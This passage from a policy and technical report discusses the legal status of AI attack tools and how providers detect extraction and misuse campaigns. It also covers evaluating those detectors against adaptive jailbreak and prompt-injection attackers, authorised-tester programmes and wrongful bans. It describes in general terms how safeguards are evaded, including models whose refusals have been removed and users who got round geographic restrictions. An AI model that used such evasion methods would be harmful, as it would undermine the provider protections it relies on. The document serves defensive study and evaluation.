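British law puts more weight on what the supplier thinks. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to make, adapt or supply an article, which can be a program or data, intending someone to use it for computer misuse. It is also an offence to supply one "believing that it is likely" to be used that way, even if the supplier doesn't want this to happen. The section has no explicit exception for security research, so researchers' legal risk depends heavily on which cases prosecutors bring. In its guidance, the Crown Prosecution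 Service tells prosecutors to consider whether a program has a substantial number of legitimate users and whether its maker developed it solely for crime.

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to prepare to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit such an offence. Security professionals feared this would cover their ordinary tools. Three people, including the head of a security company and a university lecturer, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court.

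In May 2009 the court declined to hear the complaints because it found that the complainants' normal work did not put them at risk under the law. It held that the law covers a program only if its developer made or altered it with a criminal purpose, and that this purpose must show outwardly, for example in the program's design or advertising. A program isn't covered merely because someone could use it for a crime. The court also found that someone who obtains real malware for an authorised test does not intend to prepare a crime. It did see a risk for people who pass malware to others they have no reason to trust.

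### How the laws would apply to an attack library

Suppose someone publishes an attack library for image classifiers, with instructions for users to test their own models. The table shows how the three laws would probably apply as the publisher's behaviour changes. Its entries are interpretations of the laws, not decided cases.

| What the publisher does | Budapest Convention | United Kingdom | Germany |
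|---|---|---|---|
| Posts the library for anyone to use | Not covered, because its main purpose is testing | Not covered, unless the publisher believes criminal use is likely | Not covered, because being open to misuse is not enough |
| Sends it to a man who says he will use it to break into a bank's accounts | Probably not covered, because the program has not changed | Covered, because of what the publisher now believes | Probably not covered, though the publisher may be guilty of aiding the break-in |
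| Adapts it to defeat the bank's face login and advertises it to thieves | Covered | Covered | Probably covered, because the advertisement shows its purpose |

The first row is less certain in the UK than it looks. A publisher whose library has 100,000 users may be almost sure that at least one of them will misuse it, even though any given copy is very unlikely to be used in a crime. A court could therefore reach a different answer depending on whether it considered the library as a whole or each copy supplied. The Crown Prosecution Service's questions about legitimate users make a prosecution unlikely, but they don't establish which approach a court would take.

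All three laws also depend on a separate computer offence. Defeating a face login is clearly covered, because it gives the attacker access without permission. Using a properly paid account to get a chatbot to break its developer's rules is much less clearly an offence of this kind. An extraction campaign falls between these two cases, because the operator has working accounts but may have lied to get them. The laws predate these kinds of attack on models, and they fit stolen keys much better than misleading inputs.

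Computer misuse laws apply least well to programs that remove a model's refusals, because a person who changes a downloaded model on their own computer hasn't broken into or damaged anyone else's. A seller who advertises the modified model for writing malware takes a greater legal risk, especially in the UK, where section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act covers articles that assist an offence. Otherwise, prosecutors would generally have to charge users for what they did with the model's answers.

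### The argument over removal

The strongest reason to remove tools is that most people who misuse them couldn't have written them. Microsoft alleges that de3u let less sophisticated criminals exploit stolen keys without writing code. Some of those users would probably have given up if they had needed to build their own client and proxy. Removal can also protect people outside the dispute, such as the women in the sexual images, long before a court reaches a verdict.

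Researchers reply that defenders need the same programs. Dekker could describe the fixed lists in Kiro-account-manager because its code was public, and LightShed trained its detector by running Nightshade. If hosts had deleted both programs, existing users would have kept their copies, but defenders would have found the programs harder to get. Researchers also publish attack code so that others can check whether a claimed defence works.

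In March 2021 GitHub removed a researcher's demonstration of how to exploit flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server that criminals were attacking at the time. Other researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. In June GitHub changed its rules to explicitly allow dual-use security research, but kept the right to restrict projects that support an attack in progress.

That rule seems roughly right for machine-learning tools too. Deleting a general attack library would inconvenience many researchers and hardly affect an attacker who already has it. A proxy that runs on stolen keys has no comparable research use, and shutting it down cuts off every customer at once. Account farms are harder to judge because their code is useful for writing detection signatures but is mainly used for fraud. A host could remove the public project and keep a copy for researchers who can show they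 work on detection.

### How companies share what they find

An operator banned by one company can move to a competitor the same day. Companies can help each other recognise such operators by sharing indicators, which are traces such as a prompt template or an unusual mail domain. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others do some of this sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

The exchange was still limited in April 2026 because companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The article argues that courts would probably accept a narrow exchange of security information, but that cautious company lawyers will hold it back until the government gives clear guidance. Its author works for the Law Reform Institute, which has asked the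 US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission for it.

In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about ordinary cyber threats. Congress wrote a similar protection into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A Just Security article calls for the same two steps, an agency statement and a statute, for attacks on AI models.

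The antitrust risk also depends on how companies act on a shared indicator. If three developers tell each other that a template belongs to an extraction pipeline, they are exchanging facts about an attack. Agreeing not to serve a certain customer would be much closer to a joint boycott, which antitrust authorities would have more reason to investigate. Each company should therefore check the indicator against its own records and decide for itself how to respond.

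Separate decisions also limit the damage from mistakes. If one developer wrongly bans a small business and shares its payment card as an indicator, and every recipient blocks that card automatically, the business loses access to all the leading models. An indicator is more useful if it comes with the date, the reason for suspicion and the number of ordinary customers who match it.

Some indicators contain personal data, and disguising them takes care. A company might share a hash of a card number instead of the number itself. But if the first six digits identify the bank and the last is a check digit, only a billion possibilities remain, and a computer could quickly try them all and recover the number. A salt known only to the participating companies would stop outsiders from doing this, but not the participants.

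### What US policy on distillation requires

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum called NSTM-4 about foreign campaigns to distil American models. The Tribune's *US flags industrial-scale AI model distillation by Chinese firms* quotes its four commitments. The administration would:

- tell US AI companies about foreign extraction attempts, including the tactics and the actors
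- help companies coordinate with each other
- develop best practices with industry for finding and stopping such campaigns
- explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable

The memorandum is addressed to the heads of government departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). None of the four commitments requires an AI company to detect extraction, report it or share indicators. Defense One (2026) notes that the memorandum names no companies responsible for the campaigns, whereas the joint advisory of September named six.

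A second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI, including from "malicious distillation attacks". The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, testing systems together and helping to vet staff. The memorandum does not define a malicious distillation attack, so it leaves open how officials should distinguish one from a customer's ordinary use of a model's answers.

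On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security, the bill would give the government 180 days to identify the foreign organisations behind extraction attacks and the companies that supply them with fraudulent accounts. The government would then have to report to Congress and publish a list of attackers. The bill would also set up a confidential system through which developers could voluntarily send information to the government.

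Under the bill, officials would have to decide whether to add the identified organisations to the Entity List, which restricts exports to those on it. The president could also choose to freeze their assets in the United States. Just Security argues that this discretion gives the government bargaining power, since it could withhold sanctions if a laboratory stopped its campaigns. Sceptics point to a long record of weak American responses to Chinese copying. After the committee approved the bill, it still had to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president.

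The required government assessment could be useful even without sanctions. It could help show how much each Chinese developer depends on distillation, if it examined them separately and included enough evidence for outsiders to check.

Sanctions would also affect innocent companies. Cloud providers would have to screen customers for links to listed laboratories, and industry groups have already objected to the work involved. American businesses that built products on a listed laboratory's open-weight models could face difficult questions about their licences. The laboratories might continue through resellers in other countries, and Just Security argues that the United States will need help from foreign governments to shut those resellers down.

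## Setting thresholds and testing whether the detection works

Bans, lawsuits and shared indicators all depend on the detector picking out the right accounts. Attack tools run so few of the accounts that even if a detector classifies almost every account correctly, half of its alarms can still be false.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and attack tools run 1,000 of them. The provider's detector catches 95% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,000. It raises 950 true alarms and 999 false ones, so just under half of its alarms are right. The general formula is:

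P(tool | alarm) = d · b / (d · b + f · (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate (the share of all accounts run by attack tools), d is the share of those accounts that the detector catches, and f is the detector's false positive rate.

Overall accuracy does not show the problem. This detector classifies 99.9% of accounts correctly, but it makes 1,049 errors, more than the 1,000 made by a detector that never raises an alarm.

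With the same detector, 91% of alarms would be correct if attack tools ran 10,000 of the accounts, but only about 9% would be if they ran 100. So if a provider drives most attackers away, a larger share of its alarms will be false, even though the detector hasn't changed.

The argument comes from research on computer break-ins. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) showed that the false alarm rate limits what an intrusion detector can do, and that the rate needed may be too low to achieve. Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that people still lacked a clear idea of what counts as low. Detectors based on data mining had failed in Axelsson's time because they couldn't get below about one false alarm per thousand, the rate in this example.

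### Adding a second signal

The provider could require a second signal before it acts. If that signal has the same error rates as the first and is independent of it, it confirms about 903 of the 950 true alarms and only one of the 999 false ones. But the provider then misses about 97 attack accounts instead of 50.

Like the attributes used to link accounts, signals are rarely independent. Suppose the first signal is a connection from a cloud data centre and the second is evenly timed requests. A company that runs its monitoring software on a rented server will trigger both. The number to measure is therefore how often the second signal appears among genuine customers whom the first has already flagged.

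| Wrongly flagged customers who also set off the second signal | False alarms left | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as independence would imply | 1 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 100 | 90% |
| 40% | 400 | 69% |

The signals may be related among attack accounts too, so the figure of 903 is also uncertain. An operator careful enough to hide one trace may have hidden the other.

Two signals are more likely to be independent if they come from different parts of the business, such as payment records and prompt wording. A repeat of the same alarm adds much less evidence, because harmless monitoring software that looks suspicious once will look just as suspicious the next time.

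### A different threshold for each response

Most detectors produce a score, and the provider decides how high it must be before anything happens. The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If c is the cost of acting against a genuine customer and m is the damage that acting against an attack tool would prevent, the provider should act when:

P(tool | evidence) > c / (c + m)

If a wrongful ban costs $900 in lost business and support, and a correct ban prevents $100 of damage, the provider should ban an account only when the probability that it is running an attack tool is above 90%. Slowing an account might cost a genuine customer $5 and prevent $20 of damage, so a probability above 20% would justify it. In the earlier example, a single alarm meant a 49% probability of an attack tool, which would justify slowing the account but not banning it.

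These amounts are invented, and a real provider may underestimate c if it leaves out the customer's losses. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) counts the damage from missed attacks and the cost of running the detector. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every network alarm is expensive while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise.

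The calculation also needs a base rate, which the provider doesn't know. Checking 1,000 accounts at random wouldn't give a reliable estimate, because at a base rate of one in 1,000 there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no attack accounts. Checking a random sample of alarms is more practical. If reviewers examine 200 alarms and find 98 correct, the true share of correct alarms is probably between 42% and 56%. The provider can use this to judge how far to trust an alarm, but not to estimate how many attacks the detector has missed.

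Providers can't always check whether an alarm was correct. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who got round geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic blocked them without knowing whether they were trying to develop a pathogen. Counting this as a correct detection would be a guess, so the provider should report such cases separately.

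### Holding out whole tools

A provider that has samples of known tools can easily overestimate how well its detector works. Suppose it has recorded 1,000 sessions from each of ten scanners and sets aside a random fifth of the sessions for testing. Every scanner then appears in both the training and the test data, so the detector can score well by memorising ten sets of headers.

The provider has to hold out whole tools to learn how the detector would handle a new scanner. It trains the detector on nine of its ten scanners, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this until each has been left out once. Programs that share most of their code should count as one tool. The worst of the ten results deserves as much attention as the average, since attackers can choose which scanner to use.

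*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured this effect for input screening by training classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from a language model's internal values, using 18 datasets. The usual method, which mixes samples from all the datasets, gave AUC scores 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than holding out a whole dataset for testing. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so a detector could partly rely on a dataset's quirks instead of signs of an attack.

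A tool detector can take the same kind of shortcut. If engineers record the attack sessions in their own laboratory and the genuine ones from customers, the detector may learn to recognise the laboratory's network rather than the attack tools. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes ten common pitfalls in research that applies machine learning to security, and found them even in papers at leading conferences. They include spurious correlations, base-rate neglect and testing only in the laboratory. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises researchers to read about the ten pitfalls before designing an experiment.

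The next test uses modified copies of each tool. The tester changes one trace at a time, starting with the easiest to change, and records which change stops the alarm. If changing the client name is enough, the detector only matches that name, however complicated its design.

The genuine accounts in the test should be chosen as carefully as the attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* found that harmless prompts that merely look malicious raised the false positive rates of jailbreak detectors. The equivalents for tool detection are customers whose software behaves like an attack tool, such as the shopkeepers with their bookkeeping add-on or a company that checks its chatbot every minute. The sample also has to be large. If the actual false positive rate were 0.1%, a test of 3,000 genuine accounts would still have a 5% chance of producing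 no false alarms, so finding none among a few hundred is weak evidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

### Testing against someone who adapts

A modified copy of an attack tool still does not adapt to the detector. Real operators see which accounts stay active and change their software accordingly, as in the attacks that used rejections to adapt and defeated stateful defences.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). In the original evaluations of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr's team adapted its attacks to each defence, the success rate was above 90% for most of them. Two defences let through only about 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. People also found successful attacks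 without automated search, in every scenario of an online competition with over 500 participants.

None of the 12 was a system for linking accounts, so the results don't give a failure rate for tool detection. But they show that a good score against fixed attacks is very weak evidence of good performance against an attacker who adapts.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. A tool detector often works by making an attack slower or more expensive, so the provider should also give an informed tester a budget and record how much the tester uses. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) sets such a limit for attacks on AI agents that use websites. Its adaptive attacker gets up to ten rounds of feedback from the defended agent. Another attacker reuses material prepared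 against a different agent and gets no feedback.

The tester should work separately from the people who built the detector and use accounts the provider has set aside. It helps to run the test twice, once with the tester seeing only what a real operator would see, such as bans and error messages, and once with the tester also knowing the detector's rules.

The table shows what the results might look like for one extraction program. The figures are invented and use the earlier prices of $5 per account and 4.2 cents per answer.

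| Version of the program | Queries before detection | Accounts | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 60 | 1 | $8 | 10 minutes |
| Modified once | 2,000 | 4 | $104 | 9 hours |
| Adapted by an informed tester | 40,000 | 50 | $1,930 | 12 days |

The detector caught all three versions, so a report that gave only the detection rate would show 100% in every row. In the last row, the alarm came after 40,000 answers. Whether that is soon enough depends on how many answers the operator wants. An operator who wants 10 million would have less than 1% of them by then, but one who needed only about 5,000, like the Shanghai researchers, would have finished long before the alarm.

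Some runs will reach the budget limit without being detected. Leaving them out would make detection look faster than it is, so the provider should report their share alongside the typical time to detection.

Britain's AI Security Institute already measures safeguards by how much effort it takes to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Computer Weekly adds that the time the institute's testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail test would have shown no progress.

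### What tool detection adds to input screening

A provider that already screens inputs needs to know what tool detection adds. It can measure this directly by running input screening and tool detection on the same traffic and counting the attacks that only one of them catches. It first has to choose a common unit for the two, such as accounts flagged within a week.

Suppose testers run unfamiliar tools through 1,000 accounts mixed in with ordinary traffic.

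| | Tool detection flags the account | Tool detection misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Input screening flags the account | 250 | 100 |
| Input screening misses it | 450 | 200 |

Input screening alone catches 350 accounts, and adding tool detection raises the total to 800. Tool detection flags 700 accounts but adds only 450, because screening already catches the other 250. The provider should do the same count for genuine customers, because tool detection may also add false alarms.

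With real attackers nobody knows the fourth number in the table, but the overlap gives a rough estimate of the total. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two separate catches:

total ≈ (350 × 700) / 250 = 980

This estimate is close to the true value of 1,000 because the two methods are nearly independent in the example. If both methods detect crude tools but miss careful ones, their detections will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

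During the comparison, both systems should record their alarms without blocking anything. Otherwise the classifier might refuse the first few requests, and the operator might leave before any pattern had formed. A provider can't let real requests about nerve agents through for an experiment, so testers can use harmless questions that the classifier has been set to treat as forbidden.

A silent comparison leaves out the extra attempts that refusals provoke. To include them, the provider could let the classifier refuse requests as usual, apply tool detection's bans to a random half of the suspected operators, and compare how many answers each half obtains. It should randomise by operator rather than by account, because an operator with only some accounts banned could move its traffic to the others.

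No provider seems to have published a comparison of this kind. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes the closest worked method. Testers try to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer plots how many requests succeed against the time the testers spend. The developer then adjusts the curves for measures it has assessed separately, including account bans. Comparing the curves before and after the adjustment would show what the bans add, if the developer's estimate of their effect were right.

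### Authorised testers

Security staff run the same software as attackers, so a detector that correctly recognises garak can still flag the wrong person. A provider can reduce these mistakes by asking testers to register beforehand the accounts, addresses and dates they will use. The detector should still record alarms from those accounts, but without triggering a response. These records are valuable because they cover some of the few cases where the provider knows for certain which tool was running. The exemption also needs narrow limits, or anyone who steals a tester's key will be exempt too.

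The large providers' arrangements in 2026 mostly cover people who use a model to test other systems. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three levels of access since October. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, which covers work such as malware analysis. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised break-in tests, and Specialized Access is for tests of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

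Organisations on the first two levels must replace their API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer accept long-lived keys. Approved testers may still have requests refused. Anyone Anthropic turns down can apply again after a week.

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical security key and pass an identity check, and its support staff can't overturn a failed check. One security researcher complained on OpenAI's forum that Anthropic had approved him immediately but OpenAI had refused him, even though he had passed the identity check. His account is unconfirmed, but it shows how one company can refuse a tester whom another has approved.

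OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that its automated safeguards may flag legitimate research. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can temporarily suspend an entire organisation. If the organisation sends a separate identifier for each user, the suspension can be limited to one user, after human review and warnings. Testers who need access before the seven-day period ends can contact support. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* described a milder response that sent suspicious requests to a less capable model. It also announced plans to judge individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases.

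People who attack the model itself need a different kind of permission. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that AI companies discouraged independent safety research by implicitly threatening to ban researchers who exposed flaws. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published safe-harbour terms for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts them authorises good-faith testing and gives the researcher legal protection. According to CyberScoop, the terms build on the US Justice Department's decision four years earlier to stop seeking charges over good-faith security research.

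In its general safe-harbour guidance, HackerOne excludes research done for extortion and tells researchers to ask first about borderline cases. Safe-harbour terms don't stop an automatic detector from closing a researcher's account, so they work best together with registration. Anthropic has also opened a HackerOne programme through which researchers can report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute support such programmes but warn that sorting the reports can be a significant burden, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

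### Customers banned by mistake

The best public figures on wrongful bans are Anthropic's counts of appeals, though these cover every kind of violation. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026. The report's January edition lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the previous six months, so bans rose almost eightfold.

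About 11% of the appeals succeeded, up from 4% in the second half of 2024, for which Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals. The increase may mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously.

The number of wrongful bans in early 2026 is very uncertain. If every wrongly banned customer appealed and won, there were 42,000, or one ban in 270. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, there were about 1.2 million. The second figure is probably far too high, because innocent customers have much more reason to appeal than account farms do. Calculating a false positive rate would also require the number of genuine accounts.

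In January 2026 Anthropic blocked programs such as OpenCode, which sent headers imitating Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding program. The imitation let subscribers run automated work at a flat monthly price. Anthropic blocked the programs intentionally, but an employee acknowledged that abuse filters had also automatically banned some users' accounts by mistake, VentureBeat reports. The company said it was reversing those bans. At OpenAI, a technical fault in the verification process led the company to remove some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue. OpenAI apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

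The evidence for other cases comes from the customers themselves. PiunikaWeb (2026) quotes a subscriber who said Anthropic banned him just after he renewed for a year, because he had built an app that tracked his usage. In *Appeal for Antigravity account ban*, a post on Google's developer forum, a university teacher says he lost access to Antigravity, a Google coding product, after a language model recommended an add-on. He says he didn't know the add-on worked as a reverse proxy. If that is true, the detector identified the software correctly, and the mistake was treating its presence as proof of intent.

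A warning would probably have been enough in the teacher's case. Another post on the same forum, *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, asks Google to replace permanent bans with usage limits when an agent sends too many requests. That would suit customers who misunderstood the rules, but it would also benefit an operator with thousands of accounts.

Appeals need to go to someone who can see the evidence and reverse the decision, ideally someone who didn't make it. Customers also need access to their work while they wait. Anthropic lets people with banned individual accounts log in to export their data, so they can at least keep what they stored there.

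### The privacy cost of linking users

False alarms intrude on customers' privacy even when nobody loses an account. In the example at the start, staff who reviewed every alarm would look through the records of 999 innocent customers to find 950 attack accounts. Requiring a second automatic signal before a person opens the records would spare most of the innocent customers, provided the two signals were close to independent.

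Linking accounts creates a further risk because people may have kept them separate on purpose. Suppose a nurse uses one account for work and another, under a different email address, to ask about her own illness, but pays for both with the same card. A reviewer investigating the work account could open the other one, even though neither has broken a rule. The provider can reduce the harm by initially showing reviewers the links without the conversations, and by deleting links that don't lead to a case.

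The measures that protect customers from group bans can also make individuals easier to track. For example, if a business sends OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI can link each user's requests over time. The business can use a random code instead of a name, but the requests may still reveal who the user is.

Registered testers have to hand over the most information. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI checks applicants' government identity documents. Anthropic asks individual applicants for a photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. It also requires most members of its programme to let it retain their data, which may include details of security flaws that their employers haven't yet fixed.
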